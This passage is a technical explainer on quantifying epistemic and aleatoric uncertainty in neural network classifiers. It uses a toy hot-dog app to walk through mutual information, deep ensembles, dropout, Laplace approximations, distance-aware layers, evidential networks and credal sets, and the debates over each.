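H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

With base-2 logarithms, entropy is measured in bits. It is 1 bit at p = 0.5 and 0.14 bits at p = 0.98, and it falls to 0 as p approaches 0 or 1. With more labels, entropy is the sum of −p log₂ p over all of them, and its maximum rises to 3.32 bits for ten equally likely labels.

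Suppose there are M models, for example networks that a developer trained separately, and model m gives the photo a probability p_m of "hotdog". Write p̄ for the average of these probabilities. Then

H(p̄) = (1/M) Σ_m H(p_m) + I

The left side is the total uncertainty. The first term on the right, the average entropy of the individual predictions, is the aleatoric part. The remainder, I, is the mutual information between the label and the choice of model, the usual measure of epistemic uncertainty. It can't be negative, because the entropy of the average prediction is at least as high as the average entropy of the individual predictions.

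The Bayesian version replaces the M models with a probability distribution over all possible weights w, given the training data D:

I = H[p(y | x, D)] − E_w H[p(y | x, w)]

Here x is the photo, y is its label and E_w is the average over that distribution. Depeweg, Hernández-Lobato and colleagues worked out the split for Bayesian neural networks in *Decomposition of Uncertainty in Bayesian Deep Learning for Efficient and Risk-sensitive Learning* (2017). A review, *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026), still presents it as the standard choice for OOD detection.

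Three sets of predictions from four models show how the formula behaves:

| Predictions of "hotdog" | Average | Total (bits) | Aleatoric (bits) | Epistemic (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.98, 0.98, 0.02, 0.02 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.14 | 0.86 |
| 0.50, 0.50, 0.50, 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 |
| 0.98, 0.98, 0.98, 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.14 | 0.14 | 0 |

When two models give "hotdog" a probability near 1 and two give it a probability near 0, the average is 0.5, although each model's own prediction is nearly certain. The uncertainty is therefore almost all epistemic, meaning it is about which model is right. When all four models return 0.5, as they might for the foil package, the average and the total uncertainty are the same as before, but the epistemic part is zero because the predictions are identical. It is also zero when all four return 0.98, whether or not the photo shows a hot dog.

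The epistemic part can also be interpreted as the improvement in prediction a learner can expect from finding out the true label probabilities first, as Hofman, Sale and Hüllermeier (2025) describe in *Uncertainty Quantification for Machine Learning*. They score predictions by the log loss, which is −log₂ of the probability given to the correct label. When the models are split two against two, predicting 0.5 gives a loss of 1 bit. A learner who knew which pair of models was right would have an average loss of 0.14 bits, so this knowledge reduces the expected loss by 0.86 bits.

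Mutual information should pick out unfamiliar photos better than total entropy does, because total entropy is also high for familiar but ambiguous images. In *Understanding Measures of Uncertainty for Adversarial Example Detection*, Smith and Gal (2018) give the example of a handwritten digit that could be a 1 or a 7. Its total entropy is high, but models that have learned the task should give similar probabilities for the two digits, so its mutual information should be low. Far from the training data, little constrains the models' predictions, so in theory they should differ and both measures should rise.

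Smith and Gal also point out that mutual information cannot exceed total entropy. If the averaged output for a ketchup shoe is 0.98, its epistemic uncertainty is at most 0.14 bits under any method that measures it with mutual information. It can be high only if the individual predictions disagree enough to pull their average away from 0 and 1.

### Four rules that fit the same photos

The unseen combination is a simple example of such disagreement. In the earlier training set, every hot dog has ketchup and nothing else does. If sausage and ketchup are treated as yes-or-no features, there are four kinds of photo, and the training set determines the label for two of them. If each rule must give a definite label, exactly four rules fit the training set. One labels a photo "hotdog" if it shows a sausage, another if it shows ketchup, the third if it shows both, and the fourth if it shows either.

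| Photo | "Sausage" | "Ketchup" | "Both" | "Either" | Epistemic uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hot dog with ketchup | yes | yes | yes | yes | 0 bits |
| Shoe with ketchup | no | yes | no | yes | 1 bit |
| Hot dog without ketchup | yes | no | no | yes | 1 bit |
| Shoe without ketchup | no | no | no | no | 0 bits |

Two of the rules classify the ketchup shoe as a hot dog and two do not. If the rules are equally probable, the average prediction is 0.5 and the total uncertainty is 1 bit. Each rule gives a definite answer, so the whole bit is epistemic. Hüllermeier and Waegeman discuss this kind of learning using the term "version space", the set of all rules that make no mistakes on the training data.

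The bit is also the amount a learner would expect to find out about which model is right from one labelled ketchup shoe. This is because mutual information is symmetric. Learning the label is expected to reduce uncertainty about the model by as much as learning which model is right would reduce uncertainty about the label. Houlsby, Huszár and colleagues (2011) use this symmetry in *Bayesian Active Learning for Classification and Preference Learning* for active learning, in which a program chooses the examples that people should label next.

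Here the learner starts with four equally probable rules, so it has 2 bits of uncertainty about which is correct. Labelling the ketchup shoe "not hotdog" eliminates "ketchup" and "either", which leaves 1 bit. Labelling a plain hot dog then eliminates one of the two remaining rules, "sausage" or "both", and leaves no uncertainty. Labelling another shoe without ketchup would eliminate nothing, which fits its score of zero.

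The result depends on the weights given to the rules. If "ketchup" and "either" together have 90% of the weight, the epistemic uncertainty for the ketchup shoe falls to 0.47 bits, and at 99% it falls to 0.08 bits. We should expect unequal weights because gradient descent on the two-feature classifier favoured ketchup.

Epistemic uncertainty also depends on which rules the learner considers. Hüllermeier and Waegeman note that more restrictive assumptions leave less uncertainty, and looser ones can leave too much. Adding mustard as a third yes-or-no feature, absent from every training photo, makes eight kinds of photo possible. The training set covers only two of them, so 64 possible rules fit it. On each of the other six kinds, 32 rules answer "hotdog" and 32 answer "not hotdog".

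If the classifier has no preference among the 64 rules, every new kind of photo gets a full bit of epistemic uncertainty, including an ordinary hot dog with ketchup and mustard. The measure then detects novelty perfectly, but the classifier can't generalise. A useful classifier has to prefer some rules to others, so it will be confident about some photos unlike any in its training set. That confidence is desirable for the hot dog with mustard, but may not be for the ketchup shoe.

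### A sauce that never appears in training

Mustard also works as an example of an unseen feature in a model with continuous weights. (The app's 3,000 hot dog photos surely included some mustard, so this is a toy case.) A Bayesian learner starts with a prior, a probability distribution over the weights before any training. It then multiplies the probability of each setting of the weights by how well that setting predicts the training labels. After rescaling, the result is the posterior:

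p(w | D) ∝ p(w) × p(D | w)

Suppose mustard, like the blue sauce earlier, has strength 0 in every training photo. Every value of its weight then predicts the labels equally well, so the posterior for that weight is the same as the prior, provided that the prior treats the weight as independent of all the others. *Dangers of Bayesian Model Averaging under Covariate Shift* (Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues, 2021) proves this for any input that is zero throughout training.

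Now take the ketchup shoe, whose logit was 4 after longer training, and add some mustard. With mustard of strength m and weight w_m, the logit becomes

z = 4 + w_m·m

Suppose the prior for w_m is a bell curve centred on 0 with standard deviation 2, and the mustard has strength 2.5. The average logit stays at 4 because positive and negative weights are equally likely, but the logit's standard deviation is now 2 × 2.5 = 5, so its variance is 25. In about a fifth of the posterior, the mustard weight is negative enough to change the answer to "not hotdog".

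The prediction is the average of the sigmoid over all these logits. That average has no exact formula, but the standard probit approximation comes close. Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig (2020), in *Being Bayesian, Even Just a Bit, Fixes Overconfidence in ReLU Networks*, write it as

p ≈ σ(μ / √(1 + πv/8))

where σ is the sigmoid, μ is the average logit and v is its variance. With μ = 4 and v = 25, the square root is 3.29, so the effective logit is 1.22 and the probability drops from 0.98 to about 0.77. A similar approximation from Houlsby and colleagues puts the epistemic part at about half a bit. Before the mustard, with the other weights fixed, it was zero.

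The app would still answer "hotdog". Kristiadi and colleagues show that under this approximation the probability never crosses 0.5, so the extra uncertainty lowers confidence without correcting the label. It also lowers confidence in correct answers. For a real hot dog with ketchup and the same mustard, confidence falls from 0.993 to 0.82. A flag on either photo would correctly indicate that the mustard is unfamiliar, but it wouldn't show whether the label is wrong.

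The expected rise in uncertainty depends on three assumptions. First, mustard must have its own input, but in a real network a yellow smear would probably activate filters already trained on bananas or taxis. Second, the prior must be broad, because a narrow one keeps the mustard weight near zero. Third, the mustard weight must be independent of the other weights in the prior, because otherwise training on ketchup could also constrain the mustard weight.

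The ketchup shoe without mustard can have some epistemic uncertainty for the same reason. In training, ketchup has strength 3 whenever sausage has strength 1, so the photos determine only the combined weight w_s + 3w_k, not how it is split between the two features. Raising the sausage weight by 3 and lowering the ketchup weight by 1 leaves every training prediction unchanged but lowers the shoe's logit by 3. Izmailov and colleagues prove that if the weights have independent bell-curve priors of equal width, the posterior matches the prior along any such direction. This adds 0.9 times the prior variance of a single weight to the variance of the shoe's logit.

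In the table, the average logit is fixed at 4 and the prior varies. The middle column includes only the uncertainty about the mustard weight, and the last column includes only the uncertainty about the split between sausage and ketchup.

| Standard deviation of the prior | Shoe with ketchup and mustard | Shoe with ketchup only |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.96 | 0.98 |
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.97 |
| 2 | 0.77 | 0.93 |
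| 4 | 0.65 | 0.82 |

A bell-curve prior makes small weights more probable, and the maximum-margin rule also favours them, so the Bayesian learner still tends to count ketchup as evidence of a hot dog. With the prior that took mustard to 0.77, the ketchup shoe's predicted probability of being a hot dog stays at 0.93. Its total entropy is therefore about 0.37 bits, and its epistemic uncertainty must be smaller than that, compared with a full bit under the four equally probable rules.

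More ketchup doesn't necessarily make the model more uncertain. Kristiadi and colleagues prove that bell-curve uncertainty about the weights of a two-class ReLU network, a common type, limits the network's confidence as an input moves ever further from the data. But the limit can be high. If the ketchup weight averages 3 with a standard deviation of 1.5, the probability levels off at about 0.96.

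Izmailov and colleagues found the mustard effect in small but real networks by sampling weights with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, a very slow method that comes close to the true posterior. The corner pixels of MNIST digits are always black, so the weights attached to them never affect a training prediction. Along directions in which the training images hardly vary, the sampled first-layer weights followed the prior almost exactly. Ordinary training set these weights close to zero, so a new feature along those directions has little effect on the network's predictions.

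They were mainly interested in how this harms accuracy. On the most heavily pixelated CIFAR-10 images, a Bayesian average of networks got 44% right, against 69% for a single ordinarily trained network, even though it was more than five points better on normal test images. The random weights that should make unfamiliar inputs stand out also make the predictions for them worse. That may be acceptable if the system will reject those images anyway, but not if it still has to label them.

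### Disputes over the definition

Researchers disagree about whether mutual information should be called epistemic uncertainty. ICLR Blogposts' *Reexamining the Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty Dichotomy* describes a learner that has narrowed its options to two models, one that predicts label 0 with certainty and one that predicts label 1 with certainty. The learner has maximal epistemic uncertainty if the term means disagreement between models, but almost none if it means the number of models that still fit, because the learner has ruled out everything in between. A third school defines epistemic uncertainty by how much training data lies near the input, and under that definition the example doesn't determine how much the learner has.

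The ketchup shoe is in the same position, since each of the four rules gives it either 0 or 1. It therefore has a full bit of epistemic uncertainty only under the disagreement definition. A learner that considers every probability from 0 to 1 equally plausible looks more like one in complete ignorance. Its total uncertainty is also 1 bit, but its mutual information is only 0.28 bits. *An Isotropic Approach to Efficient Uncertainty Quantification with Gradient Norms* (2026) lists this among the known objections to mutual information and uses the variance of the models' predictions instead.

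The same list includes the complaint that mutual information doesn't reliably increase when the models' predictions spread out around an unchanged average. This is hard to reconcile with a short proof by Hofman and colleagues that such a spread can never reduce it. The objection that mutual information depends on where the predictions lie is sounder. Predictions of 0.4 and 0.6 give 0.03 bits, while predictions of 0.8 and 1, which are equally far apart, give 0.11 bits. Toure and Stephens (2026), in *Not Just How Much, But Where*, defend a similar sensitivity in their own measure because plain variance is close to zero for low-probability classes, however much the models disagree about them.

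*Subjective Risk Decomposition* (2026) tabulates several other formulas, which differ in which distribution they compare with which. One of them, reverse mutual information, gives 1.84 bits instead of 0.86 for the predictions 0.98, 0.98, 0.02 and 0.02. It still gives zero when all four models agree, so the choice of formula matters for a detector only if it changes how photos rank.

A more practical worry is that the aleatoric and epistemic parts may not be separable in trained networks. ICLR Blogposts reports that Mucsányi and colleagues tested twelve methods and found rank correlations between 0.8 and 0.999 for the two estimates. If both estimates rank photos in nearly the same order, then distinguishing four undecided models from four that disagree with each other has little practical use, even though the arithmetic is correct.

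*Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (Bickford Smith, Kossen and colleagues, 2025) argues that mutual information only estimates how much uncertainty further data would remove, using the model's own beliefs about that data. The estimate can be far off. For a coin whose possible biases are all equally plausible, the mutual information is 0.28 bits. Enough tosses will remove the full 1 bit of uncertainty about the next toss if the coin is in fact two-headed, but none if it is fair.

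Bickford Smith and colleagues ran experiments on models simple enough for exact Bayesian calculation, trained on 1 to 1,000 observations. Mutual information was often a poor estimate of the long-run reduction in uncertainty when there was little data, but it improved as data accumulated. It was better than total entropy at choosing which examples to label, even in setups where it was the worse estimate. They suggest this is because mutual information tracks what a model would learn about its weights from the next observation, which is closer to what active learning needs.

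They also argue that how much uncertainty further data would remove depends on how the data is collected. For the ketchup shoe, another 147,000 photos from the same source would not eliminate any of the four rules if none of them showed ketchup without a sausage. A developer could reduce the shoe's one bit of epistemic uncertainty only by photographing the missing combinations.

They list the common assumption that epistemic uncertainty rises with distance from the training data as one of the field's misleading claims. The mustard calculation still holds, but uncertainty rose there because the model had a broad prior on an independent weight. A model without those properties may not show the same rise.

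Aldomà, Gurbindo and Brando (2026), in *Position*, accept the arithmetic but reject the step from an unfamiliar photo to disagreement about its label. Both parts of the entropy take the photo as given and concern only what to call it. Neither measures how likely such a photo was to turn up in the first place. They propose adding that as a third kind, domain uncertainty, and modelling the photo and the label jointly:

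p(x, y | D) = p(x | D) × p(y | x, D)

Mutual information comes entirely from the second factor. In an ensemble of M networks, it also can't exceed log₂ M bits, or 2.32 bits for five networks. That limit doesn't affect Not Hotdog, where having two labels already caps mutual information at 1 bit. Their other objection, that all the models may extrapolate with the same misplaced confidence, does matter for the app. In the four-rule example, the ketchup shoe gets its full bit only because the set includes every rule that fits. If each of a developer's networks has learned the "ketchup" rule or the "either" rule, the epistemic uncertainty is zero, even though the shoe is just as unfamiliar.

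## How the estimates are computed in neural networks

A reader can work through four rules, or a single weight for mustard, by hand. A real network has far too many weights for that, so practical methods replace the posterior with something easier to compute. Each method varies something different and makes its own assumption about why an unfamiliar photo should get a higher uncertainty estimate.

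### Why the exact posterior is out of reach

Written out in full, the posterior over a network's weights is

p(w | D) = p(w) p(D | w) / ∫ p(w′) p(D | w′) dw′

The top of the fraction is easy to compute for any one setting of the weights. It takes one pass through the training photos to multiply the probabilities the network gives to the correct labels. The bottom is the sum of the same quantity over every possible setting. The two-feature classifier has two weights and a bias, so trying 100 values of each means a million settings. Spencer's small replica of the app has about 136,000 parameters. Even with two values for each, the number of settings would have about 41,000 digits.

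Prediction needs another integral over all the weights. Ulmer, Hardmeier and Frellsen (2021), in *Prior and Posterior Networks*, describe the usual way around it, which is to average over M sampled settings:

p(y | x, D) ≈ (1/M) Σ_m p(y | x, w_m), with each w_m drawn from p(w | D)

Izmailov and colleagues sampled the weights with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, which avoids computing the denominator in Bayes' rule but is very slow. Most practical methods therefore draw the weights from a distribution that is easier to sample from, or produce a distribution over predictions directly without sampling weights.

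### Deep ensembles

Lakshminarayanan and colleagues proposed deep ensembles in 2017. The recipe is short:

```
for m = 1 to M:
    set the weights at random
    train on all the photos, in a random order
for a new photo:
    p_m = output of network m
    p̄ = average of p_1, ..., p_M
    epistemic uncertainty = H(p̄) − average of H(p_m)
```

The last line is the mutual information from before. The same number is also the average distance of the individual predictions from their mean, if the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another, serves as the distance:

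I = (1/M) Σ_m KL(p_m ‖ p̄)

Suppose five networks estimate the probability that a shoe with ketchup on it is a hot dog as 0.98, 0.95, 0.99, 0.90 and 0.30. The average is 0.82. The epistemic uncertainty is 0.30 bits, of which 0.19 come from the network that returned 0.30.

The method relies on networks with different random starts agreeing where the training photos determine the answer and disagreeing elsewhere. In the two-feature classifier, gradient descent changes neither the mustard weight nor the split between sausage and ketchup, so each network keeps its random starting values for both. If the starting weights had a standard deviation of 2, an ensemble would reproduce the earlier Bayesian result for mustard. But developers usually start with much smaller weights. With a standard deviation of 0.1, mustard of strength 2.5 typically changes a logit of 4 by only 0.25. In a deep network,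 the random start also influences which features the earlier layers learn, and these differences probably cause most of the useful disagreement.

Pretraining reduces the variety among the networks in an ensemble. The software package and benchmark *probly* (Hofman, Damke and colleagues, 2026) uses ten networks per ensemble. When all ten start from the same pretrained weights, they differ only because of the randomness of training.

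Some cheaper versions share most of the network. A subensemble trains one set of early layers and several output layers. A BatchEnsemble keeps one weight matrix W and multiplies it, entry by entry, by a simple pattern for each member m:

W_m = W ∘ (r_m s_mᵀ)

Each member then adds only two vectors per layer, r_m and s_m. Hofman and colleagues still describe full deep ensembles as the de facto standard baseline, although these ensembles aren't strictly Bayesian.

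### Monte Carlo dropout

Dropout is a training technique that sets a random share of a layer's units (the numbers it passes on) to zero at each step, so that the network can't depend too heavily on any one of them. Developers normally switch it off after training. Gal and Ghahramani (2016) proposed leaving it on and running each photo through the network M times:

p_m = f(x; w, b_m)

Here b_m is a new random mask that sets which units stay on. The M predictions then go into the same mutual information formula used for an ensemble. Hofman and colleagues use 100 passes and remove each unit with probability 0.5.

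In the two-feature classifier after longer training, ketchup adds 9 to the shoe's logit and the bias subtracts 5, leaving 4. Suppose four units carry the ketchup signal equally, and dropout removes each unit with probability 1/2 and doubles the survivors to keep the average unchanged. If j of the four survive a pass, the logit is 4.5j − 5. This is negative when none or one survives, so on average 5 passes in 16 label the shoe "not hotdog". If a fifth unit carries the sausage signal, a real hot dog gets the wrong label in 3 passes in 16. Dropout therefore makes the shoe look only slightly more uncertain than the hot dog.

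If 100 units carried the ketchup signal instead of four, the shoe's logit would have a standard deviation of 0.9, and about 98% of passes would produce a "hotdog" probability above 0.90. The training photos could be the same in both cases. The spread depends on the dropout rate and how many units share a signal, while the training data affect it only through the weights.

The Bayesian interpretation treats the random masks as samples from an approximate posterior. Detecting unfamiliar photos also requires that randomly removing units changes the predictions for them more than for familiar photos. This is plausible when, as in the example, a familiar photo has several cues supporting its label and an unfamiliar one has few, but the procedure doesn't guarantee it.

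### The Laplace approximation

The Laplace approximation starts from one trained network and estimates how far its weights could move before the fit to the training photos became noticeably worse. MacKay applied it to neural networks in 1992. As Mucsányi, Kirchhof and Oh, in *Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement*, describe it, the method fits a bell curve around the trained weights, using the local curvature of the loss, after training has finished. The loss is the error that training minimises. In symbols,

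p(w | D) ≈ N(ŵ, V), with V = (A + 1/τ²)⁻¹

where ŵ is the trained weights, A is the matrix of second derivatives of the loss, and τ is the standard deviation of the prior, whose term 1/τ² goes on the diagonal. Steep curvature in some direction means that the photos determine the weights well there, so the variance is small. In a flat direction, the variance stays at the prior's.

For all 136,000 parameters of Spencer's replica, A would have about 18 billion entries. Developers therefore often apply the method only to the last layer and treat the earlier layers as fixed. For an app with a single logit, this gives

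A = Σ_i p_i(1 − p_i) φ_i φ_iᵀ and v = φᵀVφ

where φ_i is the feature vector that the earlier layers produce for training photo i, φ is the one for the new photo, and v is the variance of the new photo's logit. The probit approximation from the mustard example then turns v into a probability. Sampling logits from the bell curve gives the mutual information.

This example uses 3,000 training photos of hot dogs with ketchup, the trained weights from before, a fixed bias and τ = 2. A real hot dog with ketchup has a logit variance of 0.05, because the training photos have determined that combination of weights. The ketchup shoe has a variance of 3.6, and adding mustard of strength 2.5 raises it to about 29. The probabilities of "hotdog" for these three images are 0.993, 0.93 and 0.76, close to the earlier Bayesian results.

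The approximation assumes that an unfamiliar photo will activate features whose weights lie in flat directions of the loss. If the earlier layers turn blue sauce into the same features as ketchup, a last-layer approximation can't separate the two. The bell curve also covers only weights near those of one trained network, whereas an ensemble can include a quite different rule learned from another random start.

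Mucsányi and colleagues note that the Laplace approximation needs a separate validation set, presumably to choose settings such as τ. A more recent alternative, the variational Bayesian last layer, learns the bell curve's centre and spread during training. Hofman and colleagues include both methods.

### Distance in feature space

With a linear last layer, more ketchup in a photo always raises the hot dog logit, even if the photo is far from anything in the training data. In 2020, Jeremiah Liu and colleagues introduced the spectral-normalised neural Gaussian process (SNGP), which replaces that layer with one whose output depends on distance from the training data.

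For this to work, distances between feature vectors have to reflect distances between photos. Spectral normalisation limits how much any layer can stretch the difference between two inputs. Residual connections, which add a layer's input to its output, help to keep differences from disappearing. Together they aim for

a·d(x, x′) ≤ ‖f(x) − f(x′)‖ ≤ b·d(x, x′)

where d is the distance between two photos, f(x) is the feature vector, and a and b are positive constants.

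A Gaussian process then takes the place of the last layer. It treats the outputs for nearby feature vectors as strongly correlated and those for distant ones as almost independent. In the simplest case, with one training photo and no noise, the variance at distance r from that photo is

v = 1 − exp(−r²/ℓ²)

as a share of the prior variance, where ℓ sets the scale. It is 0 at the training photo, 0.63 at distance ℓ and 0.98 at 2ℓ. The average logit meanwhile falls back towards zero, so the probability approaches 0.5. A shoe with an extreme amount of ketchup would therefore become less certain, not more. Hofman and colleagues approximate the Gaussian process with 1,024 random features and draw 100 samples of its output per photo, which avoids repeating the rest of the network.

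Deep deterministic uncertainty (DDU), from Mukhoti and colleagues (2021), also uses spectral normalisation but keeps the ordinary output layer. After training, it fits a bell curve to the feature vectors of each class and scores a new photo by how improbable its features are:

S(x) = −log Σ_c π_c N(f(x); μ_c, V_c)

Here π_c is the share of training photos in class c, and μ_c and V_c are the mean and covariance of their features. This estimate is closer to the domain uncertainty that Aldomà and colleagues want to add than to mutual information, but it measures how rare a photo's features are, not how rare the photo itself is. It isn't mutual information because there is only one model, so there is no disagreement between models to measure.

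Weighting the classes by their shares of the training photos could make the app flag hot dogs as unfamiliar, since only 2% of those photos were hot dogs. Suppose the two classes form equally wide, round clouds in the two-feature space. A typical hot dog then scores log(0.98/0.02) = 3.9 higher than a typical photo of something else, because hot dogs are rare. A threshold that accepts 95% of familiar photos is 3.5 on the same scale, so it would flag every hot dog. Weighting the classes equally would avoid this. The effect would be smaller with hundreds of features, because scores vary much more within each class.

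Both methods assume that photos far apart in feature space differ in ways that matter. Spectral normalisation alone can't ensure this, because the distances it preserves are based on pixel values. Two photos of the same hot dog in different lighting can be far apart by this measure, while photos of a clean shoe and a shoe with ketchup on it may differ in only a few red pixels.

### Evidential networks

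An evidential network is a single network that outputs a distribution over label probabilities instead of one set of probabilities. Ulmer and colleagues trace the term "evidential deep learning" to Sensoy and colleagues (2018). The distribution is a Dirichlet, which behaves like a tally of observed labels. For K labels, the network outputs an amount of evidence e_k ≥ 0 for each label, and then

α_k = e_k + 1, S = Σ_k α_k, p_k = α_k / S, u = K / S

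The α_k define the Dirichlet, p_k is the predicted probability of label k, and u is the epistemic uncertainty, also called vacuity.

| Evidence for "hotdog" | Evidence for "not hotdog" | Probability of "hotdog" | Uncertainty u |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| 50 | 50 | 0.50 | 0.02 |
| 8 | 0 | 0.90 | 0.20 |
| 98 | 0 | 0.99 | 0.02 |

The method is appealing because it can distinguish a photo with no evidence either way from a foil package with plenty of evidence for a 50% probability, as the first two rows show.

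But the training photos come with labels, not with amounts of evidence. Tang, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Variational Inference for Evidential Deep Learning*, give the standard loss as

L = Σ_k (y_k − p_k)² + Σ_k p_k(1 − p_k)/(S + 1) + λ·KL

where y_k is 1 for the correct label and 0 for the others. The KL term penalises evidence for the wrong labels only. For a photo of a hot dog, 8 units of evidence for "hotdog" give a loss of 0.036, and 98 units give 0.0004. The loss therefore always rewards more evidence for the correct label. Tang and colleagues argue that networks respond by inflating their outputs, until even random noise gets a large amount of evidence.

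Pandey, Choi and Yu (2025) prove in *Generalized Regularized Evidential Deep Learning Models* that a training photo with zero evidence for every label produces no gradient, so the network learns nothing from it. Zero evidence is the right output for an unfamiliar photo, but a training photo can get stuck there. They add a term to the loss that increases the evidence for the correct label.

The method assumes that the learned evidence is low for unfamiliar photos. Suppose a network sets its evidence for "hotdog" to exp(z) and for "not hotdog" to exp(−z), where z is the logit defined earlier. A hot dog with ketchup gets 148 units of evidence, so the uncertainty u is 0.013. The ketchup shoe gets 55 units, so u is 0.035. A shoe with ketchup of strength 4 gets about 1,100 units, and u falls to 0.002, even though no training photo had that much ketchup.

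Two variants try to control what happens away from the training data. Prior networks, from Malinin and Gales (2018), also train on unfamiliar photos, with a flat Dirichlet as the target. Posterior networks, from Charpentier and colleagues (2020), calculate the evidence from how densely the training photos of each class surround the new one in feature space:

α_k = 1 + N_k · p(f(x) | k)

With N_k training photos in class k, a photo far from all of them gets almost no evidence. This again relies on the assumption about distance, and it also requires a good density estimate. Shen, Ryu and colleagues (2024) found in *Are Uncertainty Quantification Capabilities of Evidential Deep Learning a Mirage?* that such estimates may fail even with a moderate number of features.

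### The dispute over evidential training

Critics object that labels can't teach a network how much evidence to output. Jürgens, Meinert and colleagues (2024), in *Is Epistemic Uncertainty Faithfully Represented by Evidential Deep Learning Methods?*, show that the problem depends on the loss. If the loss scores only the average probability, it doesn't determine the amount of evidence, since α = (9, 1) and α = (900, 100) both predict 0.9. If the loss scores every probability in the Dirichlet and then averages the scores, the optimal distribution is concentrated on a single point, which means infinite evidence from a finite training set. A penalty on low uncertainty prevents this, but its strength λ then sets what they call an "uncertainty budget" for the training photos.

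They also compared the evidential networks' uncertainty with a reference, which was how much an ordinary network's predictions vary when it is retrained on fresh data. In a simulation with one input feature, they retrained the ordinary network on 100 fresh samples. The evidential networks' uncertainty differed substantially from the reference with 100, 500 and 1,000 training examples, especially where there were no data. Changing λ made little difference.

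Shen and colleagues work out exactly what a large family of evidential losses aims for. With a flat prior and unlimited data, the optimum is

α_k(x) = 1 + p(k | x)/λ

With λ = 0.01, an unmistakable hot dog gets (101, 1) and the foil package gets (51, 51). In both cases S is 102 and u is 0.02. The formula doesn't include the number of training photos, although epistemic uncertainty should shrink as data accumulate. In experiments on real images, uncertainty stayed almost constant as the training set grew, even though accuracy improved. The formula also applies only to photos like those in training, and the loss sets no target for a photo of a ketchup shoe.

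Shen and colleagues report an error in an earlier proof by Bengs and colleagues (2022), which gave the differential entropy of a single point as 0 instead of minus infinity. They reach a similar conclusion with a different argument.

Defenders have responded with a Bayesian derivation of the method. In an ordinary Bayesian update of a Dirichlet, each observed label adds 1 to its α. Liu, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Generalized Evidential Deep Learning*, treat an evidential network as a tempered version of this update, in which the network learns how much to add for each photo. They say u measures the spread of possible label probabilities under one fixed network, not uncertainty about the network's weights, and they accept that u doesn't fall to zero with more data. This definition is coherent, but it gives up the meaning that made epistemic uncertainty attractive for finding gaps in the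 training data.

Tang and colleagues derive a new loss that penalises the evidence for every label, including the correct one, and they cap how much evidence the last layer can produce. These changes should stop the evidence from inflating. But their loss, a squared error plus a divergence from a flat Dirichlet, has the same form as one that Shen and colleagues analysed, so the amount of evidence that minimises it still doesn't depend on the size of the training set.

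Neither side rules out using evidential networks as detectors. Jürgens and colleagues suggest that the method can do well at detection because a detector only has to rank photos. Shen and colleagues compare the total evidence S to the energy score, which isn't presented as a measure of epistemic uncertainty. *Supervised Evidential Learning in Next-Token Prediction* (2026) similarly says that a second-order output isn't epistemically meaningful just because a network produces it. *An Epistemic Position-Based Click Model* (2026) repeats earlier advice to treat the method as a useful heuristic. On balance, the critics seem right about the numbers themselves. An output of 55 units of evidence doesn't mean that the network has seen the equivalent of 55 similar photos.

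Shen and colleagues propose training several ordinary networks on random subsets of the data, then training one evidential network to reproduce the spread of their predictions. The evidential network then has a real target for its uncertainty, at least on the photos used to train it.

### Credal sets

A credal set is a set of probability distributions that the method treats as plausible, without weighting some above others. With two labels it is just an interval. The credal wrapper builds one from an ordinary ensemble by taking the lowest and highest probability that any network gives each label:

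p_low(k) = min_m p_m(k), p_high(k) = max_m p_m(k)

The epistemic uncertainty is the highest entropy of any distribution in the set minus the lowest. For the five networks above, the interval for "hotdog" runs from 0.30 to 0.99. It includes 0.5, so the highest entropy is 1 bit. The lowest is 0.08 bits, at 0.99, which leaves an epistemic uncertainty of 0.92 bits. The mutual information of the same five predictions was 0.30 bits. The wrapper also changes the single prediction from the ensemble's average, 0.82, to the middle of the interval, 0.645.

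One network whose predictions differ from the rest therefore has much more influence on the wrapper's estimate. This helps if that network is the only one that learned the right rule, but it causes more false alarms if the network is badly trained. Like an ensemble, the wrapper detects unfamiliar images by comparing networks trained from different random starts, but it uses their most extreme predictions instead of their average disagreement.

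Other methods make the networks differ on purpose. The credal relative likelihood method gives each network in a group a strong initial bias towards one label, then stops training when the network fits the data nearly as well as the best available model. For the app, one network might start out labelling everything "hotdog" and another "not hotdog". The two should still disagree on images where training does little to correct the initial bias.

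Efficient credal prediction uses one trained network instead of a group. It derives bounds on each label's probability from how much worse the network would fit the training data if its predictions shifted. In *Epistemic Deep Learning*, Manchingal (2025) develops random-set networks, which assign belief to sets of labels, such as {hotdog, not hotdog}, as well as to single labels. The width of the resulting credal set measures epistemic uncertainty.

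### Training time and prediction time

The table applies the settings of Hofman and colleagues to the Not Hotdog network, with its 80 hours of training. It leaves out small differences in time per step between the methods.

| Method | Training | Extra step after training | Work per photo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deep ensemble | 10 networks, 800 hours | None | 10 passes |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 1 network, 80 hours | None | 100 passes |
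| Last-layer Laplace | None beyond the original 80 hours | 1 pass through the training photos | 1 pass and a small matrix calculation |
| SNGP | 1 network, 80 hours | None | 1 pass and 100 samples of the output |
| DDU | 1 network, 80 hours | 1 pass through the training photos | 1 pass and a density calculation |
| Evidential network | 1 network, 80 hours | None | 1 pass |
| Credal wrapper | 10 networks, 800 hours | None | 10 passes |

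In experiments on ImageNet, a single network took about 3 hours to train and the ensemble-based methods took about 25. An ensemble also needs space on the phone for ten networks. Dropout can need less computation at prediction time than the table suggests, because it repeats only the layers after the first random removal.

Pandey and colleagues describe credal methods as requiring more computation than Bayesian networks. This is true of methods that train several Bayesian networks with different priors, but a developer who already has an ensemble can add the credal wrapper with almost no extra computation.

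Software support also varies by method. Hofman and colleagues compared their package with three others. All four included deep ensembles, Monte Carlo dropout and the Laplace approximation, but only theirs included credal sets. For an app that has already shipped, the last-layer Laplace approximation is probably the easiest to add, because it leaves the trained weights and the predicted label unchanged.

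## Why the estimate can stay low on an unfamiliar photo

Each of these methods gives an unfamiliar photo a higher uncertainty estimate only if the photo changes something that method measures. A photo of a shoe with ketchup on it may not do so, and its estimate can then stay low.

### Networks that all learn the ketchup rule

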